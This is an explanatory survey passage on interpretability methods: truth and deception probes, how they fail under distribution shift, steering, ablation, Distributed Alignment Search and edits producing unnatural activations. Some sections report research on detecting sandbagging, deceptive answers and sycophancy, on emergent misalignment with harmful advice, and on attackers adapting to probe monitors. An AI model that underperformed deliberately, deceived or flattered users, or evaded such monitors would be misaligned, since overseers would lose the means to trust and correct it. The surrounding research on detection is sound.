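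Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for F0 to F2 became almost perpendicular to those found without this wording. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy sharply in some layers when it was present. Probes trained with the question were in some ways better. One trained on two operations averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, where the version trained without the question had transferred weakly. Replacing the question with random words moved the directions less and did not improve transfer in this way. A direction that works both with and without the question might still differ from the one that matters when an AI weighs its own plans, because the AI is then neither reading a bare statement nor answering a question about one.

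### Do more capable models solve the problem?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failures on negation came from weak models and not from the probing method. In eight Llama models, they trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in the two 13B models and the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference.

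This is good evidence of a trend, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that ranked true statements above false ones 55% of the time would have passed. They also tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how early each one finishes combining the fact with the negation. Laubrock's results also show that size is not the only factor, because fine-tuning corrected the sign of the truth direction in two models without making them larger.

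Bao and colleagues also found that their probes, trained only on simple statements, could judge answers to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they generally outperformed probes trained on those questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, about 55% of its sampled answers were right. Among the 80% of answers that the probe classified as true, 64% were right. This makes the probe a useful filter for a question-answering system, although more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

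Probes trained the same way on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real model, so the real model's probes had not just learned the task by themselves.

### An absent concept or the wrong direction

A probe may fail on shifted cases because the model has no concept that covers them, or because the model has one but the probe uses a different direction. Better examples can correct the direction, but they can't help if the concept doesn't exist, so the distinction matters for a plan that needs to locate a concept.

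Training a fresh probe on the shifted cases can show whether the activations contain information that the original probe missed. On F4, a fresh probe reached 0.82 where the F3 probe reached 0.57, so the activations did contain information about the answers that the F3 probe missed. On three-step arithmetic with the question "Is the following correct?", a fresh probe reached only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues probed only the final token, where a linear probe could find very little in this case. The information might still be present there in another form, or at an earlier position.

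A fresh probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In Laubrock's base models, probes trained on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly. Laubrock takes this as a sign that the models had combined the fact with the negation, but a detector of matching names with its sign flipped would also get every answer right, because tp is always the opposite of t when every statement is negated. The score shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but not that they contain truth as a single concept.

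A stricter test requires one direction to rank both plain and negated statements correctly. A linear probe must then give a high score when the names match and there is no "not", or when they don't match and there is one, and a low score otherwise. That pattern can't come from applying a cutoff to a weighted sum of two separate signals, one for matching names and one for "not", so the model itself must already have combined them. The F0 probes of Poulis and colleagues pass this test in the middle layers. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general truth direction fitted with Bürger's method in the larger model Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 on plain statements and 1.0 on negated ones.

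Even a good direction can be unreliable at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. *Social Priors* applied the same direction to new statements in 15 fine-tuned models and found a median AUROC of 0.96, but with a cutoff that allowed 1% false positives, the direction typically caught only half of the positives.

When several directions are available, the one that carries over to shifted cases is often not the strongest. Vicidomini combined pairs of plain statements with pairs of negated ones, without labeling which pairs were negated, and looked for the direction along which true and false statements differed most. The result nearly matched the polarity-dependent direction (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with the general one (0.157). A method that selects the most prominent direction would have chosen the wrong one here, even though the data included negations.

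In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied the choice of direction more directly, using deception instead of truth. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered honestly or deceptively. They then tested it on other datasets, including reports about insider trading (AUROC 0.706) and cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms (0.606). Fresh probes trained on the test datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect deception in those datasets.

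Yoo and Skapars split the role-playing activations into 100 components, the directions along which the activations varied most, and searched for a subset that would transfer. With between 8 and 15 of these components, a probe trained only on role-playing scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Training on the original data could therefore have produced a direction that covered both the old and new cases, but training the full probe did not. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the whole probe.

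The search used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, and nobody would have those labels for a case that people can't judge. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from its most extreme examples and rate how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, which closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the one with components chosen using labels. On sandbagging, which they describe as the dataset furthest from the training data, it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. The method therefore helped least on the kind of case where people would most need it. All the results come from one model and one training dataset.

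A larger comparison also suggests that the direction changes and the information is not lost. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, which is related to judging statements but is a different task. On their scale, 1 is the best possible score and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probe designs scored 0.63 on familiar cases, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. For long answers, the corresponding scores were 0.32, 0.03 and 0.04. The probability that the model assigned to its answer, which requires no training to use, scored 0.57 on the short answers but was useless on the long ones.

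New probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information survived the shift but its relation to the activations changed. As with the negations, this leaves open whether the model uses one concept of correctness across all the datasets or each new probe relied on its own cue.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They propose that a model can have both general and specialised truth directions. They also found that probes for factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, after the model's training as an assistant had rearranged the directions.

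*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that directions fitted on different tasks were nearly perpendicular and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer. But nearly perpendicular directions can still share a general part. Suppose g, s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. True and false statements differ along g + 3s₁ in one task and along g + 3s₂ in another, and a separate probe learns each of these directions. The cosine between the two probes is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and moving a probe to the other task cuts the gap between its scores for true and false statements to a tenth. A probe that used only g would still score true statements above false ones in both tasks if the noise were small enough.

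A falling score may also say nothing about the model's concept, because the new cases can contain less information for any method to use. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates this with small models trained to pool the results of several scientific studies. Garg compared a probe for the total weight of the evidence with a floor, the score possible from a restricted part of the input, and a ceiling, the score possible from all of it. After a shift, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe went from

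(0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 to (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82,

so its performance relative to what was possible had not declined. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the data came from a known formula. With real text, researchers can only estimate it from labeled samples.

### From chosen shifts to shifts nobody chose

A probe that ranks negations correctly does more than detect matching names, but it may still track a different concept that coincides with truth on both plain and negated statements.

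A probe's success on one shift does not reliably predict its success on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes a truth probe for medical questions that mostly kept working when the style of language changed, but failed on negation and on questions from a different set of exams. Most people would consider the change of exams small. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe could pass on negations and conjunctions but fail on a list of five cities.

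Perfect transfer can also come from a flaw that all the datasets share. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies trained on 12 facts from geography, science or history and tested on the other two subjects. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000, but the researchers warn that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the responses instead of anything specific to deception. Changing the subject cannot reveal this problem if honest and dishonest responses differ in the same superficial way in every subject.

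Published tests rarely cover many kinds of shift. Stacey and colleagues found that 54% of the papers they surveyed tested only one type, and no two papers used the same combination of datasets. They also found that design choices with little effect on familiar cases had large effects on shifted cases. For example, probes on the middle and last layers averaged 0.58 and 0.52 across two models on familiar cases, but 0.25 and −0.05 when trained on a different task. Kramár and colleagues redesigned their probes for cyberattack requests to handle long prompts, but the new probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

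A probe that passes many tests on shifted cases could still fail on many other types of shift. If researchers drew ten types of shift at random and the probe passed on all of them, they could be 95% confident only that it would fail on less than about 26% of types, because 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. In practice the sample isn't random, because researchers choose from the shifts they can think of and label.

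Bao and colleagues point to a rival that is particularly hard to eliminate. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a truth probe probably captures a mixture of what is true and what people widely believe. Let m be +1 if common opinion about a statement is right and −1 if it is wrong. The product tm is then common opinion itself, and a probe that gives it a weight of b has the score

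t(1 + ap + bm).

Tests on negation constrain a, but they barely constrain b if people judge every test statement correctly, because m is then always +1. Adding well-known misconceptions, for which m is −1, would reveal a large b. But the training text usually contains corrections of well-known misconceptions, whereas it contains only the mistake when nobody has noticed it. The people who label the test cases would make that mistake too, so a probe that tracked common opinion would match all their labels.

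## Editing a concept inside the model and watching its behaviour

Adding more labels won't reveal that a probe tracks common opinion instead of the intended concept. Editing the model's activations provides different evidence, because researchers can often predict how an edit should change the model's behaviour without knowing the right answer to the case they are testing.

### Readable concepts that the model does not use

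Suppose a language model reads a neutral report that quotes an insult. The report is followed by the words "The platform", and the model continues with "removed". A toxicity probe gives the quotation a high score, but the model might have produced "removed" without using anything the probe measures.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined such cases in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They used attribution graphs, which map how much each internal feature contributes to a chosen number, usually the score the model assigns to its next token. They also drew a second graph for each prompt, this time for the probe's concept score. They then deleted the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both, and measured the concept score and how often the next token changed.

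| Features deleted | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Deleting the features that mattered only to the probe cut the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where the score depended mostly on features that also contributed to the next token. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the probe-only features barely changed the truthfulness score. The experiment covers only one token per prompt, so the same features might still matter three sentences later, or when a user asks whether the quotation is offensive.

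A model can also fail to use a concept when it should. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to make pairs of street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was there. In the small models they tested, a linear probe could detect whether an object was present from the middle layers of the vision component through to the last layer, but the models still sometimes answered the question about the scene wrongly. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which a linear probe can't find the information either.

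### Removing, adding and copying

*Ablation* removes a concept. If u is a direction of length 1, the edit

h′ = h − (u·h)u

sets the score along u to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to u as it was. If the model then does worse at some task, it was using something in that direction. Zero is an arbitrary choice, though. If ordinary inputs score around 20 along u, a score of zero is unusual, and many researchers substitute the average instead.

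*Steering* adds a concept, by shifting the activations along a direction v with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

A common choice for v is the average of the activations on texts that show the concept minus the average on texts that don't. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried 150 concepts, from emojis to the persona of a caring friend, on three small models at many values of α. They counted an attempt as successful if the text showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Only about 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and on how they found v. The text didn't show the concept when α was small and became incoherent when α was large. The range of α that worked varied widely between concepts, so a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

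Successful steering can be hard to interpret too, because other concepts may move along with the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They located these concepts with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. By correlation, most features responded to a single concept. Mueller and colleagues then turned up the feature most closely tied to each concept and measured, with probes on the model's last layer, how far every concept moved:

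selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two models and three types of autoencoder, so on average the side effects together outweighed the intended effect, though selectivity was above 1 for a few concepts. When the researchers turned up two features at once, a concept changed by almost exactly the sum of the changes each feature caused separately. The side effects are therefore predictable, but an experimenter still can't easily tell what caused a change in behaviour. If a model recommends more watering after someone turns up "healthy tree", the cause might be the health concept or another concept that changed with it.

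Ablation and steering both insert values that the experimenter chose, which may put the model in a state it never enters by itself. An *interchange intervention* instead copies a variable's value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, so the model has computed that value itself, though in a different context.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Before researchers can copy a variable, they have to find where it sits in the activations. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds this location by training. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains DAS with a task called PriceTag, in which a language model reads a lower bound, an upper bound and an item's price, and says whether the price lies between the bounds.

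DAS starts from a *high-level causal model*, a short description of how a system might solve the task. For PriceTag, it has two intermediate variables:

- L is true if the price exceeds the lower bound.
- U is true if the upper bound exceeds the price.

The answer is "yes" if both are true and "no" otherwise. This is a hypothesis about the language model, which might work in a completely different way.

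To look for U, DAS rotates the axes of the activation space so that a few of the new axes hold it. These axes are the rows of a matrix Q. Each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The product QᵀQh is then the part of the activations h that lies along the chosen axes, and (I − QᵀQ)h is all the rest, where I is the identity matrix. To copy U from a source run into a base run, one keeps the rest from the base and takes the chosen part from the source:

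h_new = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source.

In a model with only two activations and a single axis Q = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (1, 2) has a value of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along the axis, and h_source = (−3, 1) has a value of −1.8 + 0.8 = −1. The formula gives h_new = (−0.92, −0.56), which has the source's value of −1 along the axis and the base's value of −0.4 in the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The model then continues from h_new as if it had computed these activations itself.

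Suppose that in the base run we ask the model whether a $9 item costs between $5 and $15. Both L and U are true, and the model answers "yes". In the source run, the bounds are $2 and $8 and the item costs $12, so U is false. If the chosen axes hold U, copying their values from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "no", even though the base prompt still describes a $9 item.

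That result alone would not be convincing. The axes might hold the final answer instead of U, and copying a "no" from the source would have the same effect. Other pairs of runs separate the two hypotheses:

| Base run | Source run | Answer if the axes hold U | Answer if the axes hold the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 to $15, item $9 (yes) | $2 to $8, item $12 (no) | no | no |
| $10 to $18, item $6 (no) | $5 to $15, item $9 (yes) | no | yes |

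In the bottom row, the $6 item is too cheap, and copying a true value of U doesn't change that.

Before training, Q is arbitrary, and the copies have no useful effect. DAS takes many pairs of runs and works out from the high-level causal model what each base run should answer after the copy. Call this answer y_target, written as a 1 for the right token and 0 for all others, and let y_new be the probabilities that the edited language model assigns to the tokens. Training looks for the Q that minimises

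loss(Q) = −(1/N) Σ y_target · log y_new,

where the sum runs over N pairs. If the right answer is "no" and the edited model gives it a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Only Q changes during this training, not the language model.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* measures success as the share of pairs for which the edited model gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts. Researchers should measure it on new pairs, since training selects the axes that make the copies work on the training pairs.

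In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues located the check on the lower bound around layers 8 to 10 and the check on the upper bound in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the price. They also noticed that when the price is below the lower bound, the model may take a shortcut and answer "no" without checking the upper bound. A run with a $6 item and bounds of $10 and $18 may therefore have no usable value of U to copy. The high-level model above leaves out this possible shortcut and would make some wrong predictions.

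### Predicting errors without an answer key

Huang and colleagues tested whether a variable located on familiar cases could predict when the model would go wrong on unfamiliar ones. Besides PriceTag, they used four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model picks the name that a short story mentions only once. In RAVEL, the model names the country a city is in, and in MMLU it answers multiple-choice exam questions. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and it fails if it recognises a passage.

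To make the shifted settings, they changed parts of the prompt that don't affect how the task should be solved, and kept the changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Typos lowered accuracy on PriceTag from 96% to 80%. Rewording the IOI prompt as a story with a question lowered it from 98% to 71%. In MMLU, they renamed the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option stating that A was correct.

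Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether an answer came about in the usual way. Say the model answers that some city is in Panama. The researchers copy the country variable from this run into, for example, ten runs on other cities that the model had answered correctly. If all ten now answer "Panama", the score is 1, and if only three do, it is 0.3. In general, with k such runs,

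score = (1/k) Σ [edited answer = predicted answer],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The idea is that in a properly working mechanism the answer depends on the country variable and on little else, so the variable should produce the same answer against any background. A low score suggests that the original answer depended on something else in the prompt. Nobody needs to know where the city is.

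*Value probing* takes less computation because it edits nothing at test time. The researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values on familiar cases, then use the probability of the most likely value as the score for a new input. An activation that falls between "true" and "false" gets a low score. But an activation far outside the familiar region, like the distant picture of a tree in the first section's example, can get a score near 1, although Huang and colleagues hoped such activations would score low too.

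They compared both methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its output tokens, and with probes they trained to predict correctness. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The confidence column shows the best of four ways to compute confidence, though nobody could have known in advance which would be best.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token |
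|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, pounds for dollars | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL, prompt in another language | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| RAVEL, all examples from one country | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

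Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This advantage was not apparent in familiar cases, where the simple probe on the last token beat it on PriceTag (0.96 against 0.91) and UnlearnHP (0.94 against 0.92), and plain confidence beat it on MMLU. Huang and colleagues think the method did worse on MMLU because questions about law and algebra share little beyond their format, so the high-level model describes only how the model selects an option. Value probing was disappointing overall and reached only 0.60 on RAVEL even without a shift.

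The researchers varied the size of the shift by changing which country the two example cities in the RAVEL prompt came from, before asking about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUROC of the best confidence measure fell from 0.93 with the Vietnamese examples to 0.74 with the Surinamese ones, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

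Counterfactual simulation partly answers the objection that a check must compare the model's verdict with one people already trust. It scores each new input without a trusted verdict on that input, though it needs trusted answers on the familiar cases and a correct account of how the model solves them. It also detects only one kind of fault. If the model has learned the wrong country for a city, its country variable holds the wrong value but passes it on reliably, so the score is high. The good results on RAVEL suggest that most errors there were of a different kind. Huang and colleagues had also chosen changes that don't affect the right way to solve the task. For example, a pound sign doesn't alter what "between" means, whereas a sapphire raises the question of what people meant by "diamond".

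Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy, but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

Other work also uses internal mechanisms as evidence about unfamiliar cases, sometimes without editing them. *Inside-Out* uses measures derived from the circuits of image models, the causal connections between their internal representations, to choose or monitor a model on unlabelled data. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small models to classify strings of brackets under a rule that the training data left ambiguous. They could predict how a model would treat new strings without intervening on the model, by observing its attention patterns, which show which tokens it draws on.

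### Boards that no game can reach

An older experiment tested such edits well outside the training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no board or rules. The move the model predicted as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

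Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this internal board, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a disc of the other colour on a chosen square. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers partly restored the old board. Then they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

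On 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the unedited model's moves were scored against the same boards. On another 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model had never seen a game that led to one of these boards, yet it applied the rules to them almost perfectly. The researchers could still check its moves because the rules of Othello define the legal moves on any board.

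*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) revised the earlier description by showing that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and not as black and white. A linear probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy using these labels, compared with 75% using black and white. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" if cs is +1. Accuracy was lower for black and white because a linear probe can't recover c from cs and s, just as it can't recover a statement's truth from separate signals for matching names and for "not".

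With the right labels, the edits also became simple. Adding one vector at each layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, and a similar edit emptied a square with 0.02. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use several mechanisms at once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* similarly found that the board representation affected its Othello models' predictions only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

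The training data also mattered. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. It could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can score nearly perfectly on legal moves and on probes while probably relying on memorised statistics of familiar games.

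The editing tool also affects the results. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited the representation of the board inside a chess-playing language model. Edits along directions from linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability of legal moves, compared with 41% for edits through sparse autoencoders. A researcher who tried only the autoencoders could have underestimated how much the model relies on its board representation.

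### Removing a concept during training

In the diamond example, many rules fit the same labels. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a 2025 method for influencing which of several fitting rules a model learns. Researchers look for directions that stand for concepts they don't want the model to rely on, and choose them by reading texts on which each direction is strongly active. They use no examples of the unfamiliar cases or of the behaviour they want to avoid there. They ablate the chosen directions throughout fine-tuning, and afterwards the model runs without any edits.

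One experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers, such as advice to hurt oneself, to unrelated questions. The researchers found directions that were active on texts about crime, violence or secrets. Ablating these directions reduced the harmful answers by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Ablating randomly chosen directions reduced the harmful answers less.

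In another task, the model had to complete sentences with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example that pronoun also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the stereotype when the researchers reversed the correlation. In some tasks of this kind, ablation raised accuracy on the reversed cases from near 0% to near 100%. It failed on a task that required telling two related grammatical concepts apart, because the researchers couldn't isolate the features.

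These results are evidence that the located concepts shaped the model's behaviour in situations absent from its training, which is more than a probe's score on new cases can show. But the model could still learn to bypass the ablation, or learn another unwanted rule that nobody thought to ablate.

A discussion under the post raised doubts about why the method works. Setting a score to zero also shifts the activations, so ablation might amount to steering the model towards misbehaviour during training, and training would then push it less to learn that misbehaviour itself. The researchers tested this by keeping the shift but letting training adjust the model through the ablated directions. This worked nearly as well as the full method in one model but had no benefit in the other, where blocking only the training signal through those directions recovered most of the effect. The same edit thus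 seems to have worked for different reasons in the two models. Preventing the model from learning to use the concept is a good explanation only for the second.

### Role in the model and referent in the world

Interventions show how the model uses a variable, but they don't show what the variable refers to in the world. That is easy to check in PriceTag and Othello, because a short program can compute the true value of every variable from the prices in the prompt or the moves in the game. It is harder to check for a concept like the health of a tree, which no such program can compute.

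Suppose researchers label a direction "healthy tree" when it actually tracks whether a tree has a green crown. They copy its value from a run about a leafy oak into a run about a bare one, and the model describes the bare oak as thriving. Interchange intervention accuracy could be perfect even though the label is wrong. When the model then reads about a plastic tree, it computes and uses the variable in the usual way, so counterfactual simulation also gives a high score. That method looks for inputs on which the mechanism breaks down, but here the mechanism works normally while tracking greenness instead of health.

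*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello result with an unseen caller who announces legal moves in a game you are playing. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your board. If you swapped a seed and the next call changed accordingly, you would know that the caller consults the seeds. But if the players in a second game in the same room had so far made the same moves, the seeds would match both boards, and swapping them wouldn't show which game they would match once the two diverged.

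Othello-GPT is a real case of this. Whenever black is to move, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs. Researchers who studied only those positions could have labelled the direction "black", edited it, seen the predicted moves and taken the label as confirmed. The label is wrong only when it is white's turn, so they would need to examine such a position to find the error.

Edits can still provide some evidence about reference if researchers use them to test how concepts depend on one another. If a direction stands for tree health, turning up the direction for "the roots are dying" or "made of plastic" should lower the tree's health score, even when the description of the crown stays the same. The score on a direction for green crowns would not change. Researchers can run this test without judging any particular strange tree, because they need to know only that dead roots are bad for trees.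 But they must think of the roots, and they must scrutinise the direction labelled "the roots are dying" as carefully as the one labelled "healthy tree".

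## When an edit puts the model in a state it never enters by itself

Editing a model's activations can test a concept in conditions that no labelled input creates. But if no input would make the model produce the edited activations, its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent representations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, they studied how often edits produce them and when they do harm.

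### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Interchange interventions can put a model in a state that no input produces, even though they copy only values the model has computed itself. Suppose a model has two activations, and every input puts them on a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second activation from the (0, 1) run into the (1, 0) run gives (1, 1), which is off the circle, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Copying the first activation instead gives (0, 0), the centre itself.

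Grant and colleagues prove a general version. Copying coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to produce another natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the values their coordinates take. If they also form a convex shape, one without holes or dents, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. A ball or a tilted ellipse always contains two states whose combination falls outside it. DAS rotates the axes before copying, but rotation can't turn a ball into a box. Real concepts also tend to be correlated. For example, trees with dense crowns mostly have living roots, so the corner of the box for "dense crown, dead roots" may be almost empty.

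To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with the natural ones that each edit was supposed to imitate. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other by the cheapest route. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural activations. Three methods all exceeded the baseline:

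- Mean-difference patching (steering with the difference between two averages), in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Sparse autoencoders, in the same model. Here the researchers only replaced activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so the departure appeared before anyone had turned a feature up or down.
- DAS, in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca.

Other experiments go further from natural activations on purpose. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

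### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures from the model's usual activations have no effect on later layers. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues used the example of a layer that computes h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding (1, 1) to the activations changes neither result, however unusual the new activations are. Directions like this make up the layer's null space. The edit is harmless for a claim about the layer's output but not for a claim about what each activation contributes, because both contributions change even though the changes cancel out.

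A departure can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose one activation measures a tree's height and another is positive for living trees and negative for dead ones, with larger values for taller trees. Copying the second activation from a run about a living sapling into a run about a tall living tree creates a pair of values that otherwise never occurs. If the next layer uses only the sign of the second activation, the model still treats the tall tree as alive.

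Harm arises when an edit activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

P = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

Q = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

R = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

In this example, a positive total means "healthy" and a total of zero means "sick". There are two natural states of each kind. The healthy ones average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the sick ones average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to make a sick tree healthy.

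| State | Activations | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy oak | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Healthy pine | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick oak | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sick pine | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sick oak, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sick pine, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed. The edited pine gets its positive total from P, which also responds to a natural healthy oak. The edited oak gets its entire total from R, which never responds to a natural tree. A researcher who looked only at the final classification would count the edited oak as confirmation that the direction works as expected, although the network never recognises a natural healthy tree through R.

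The same edit can have a second effect that stays dormant during the test. Grant and colleagues add a final layer with three outputs, which we can call "healthy", "sick" and "artificial", and a number v that depends on the context:

healthy = P + Q + 0.5R, sick = 0.25, artificial = R + v − 1.

The network chooses the label with the highest score, and chooses "healthy" in a tie. With v = 0, the edited oak scores 0.25 for "healthy", 0.25 for "sick" and −0.5 for "artificial", so the edit appears to work. With v = 1, the score for "artificial" rises to 0.5 and the network chooses that label instead. It would not label any unedited tree "artificial" in that context, because R is zero for all of them and their "artificial" score is only 0. Ruling out such effects would require repeating the test in every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend at least reporting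 which units an edit newly activates and varying parts of the context that should not matter.

### Pulling edits back towards natural states

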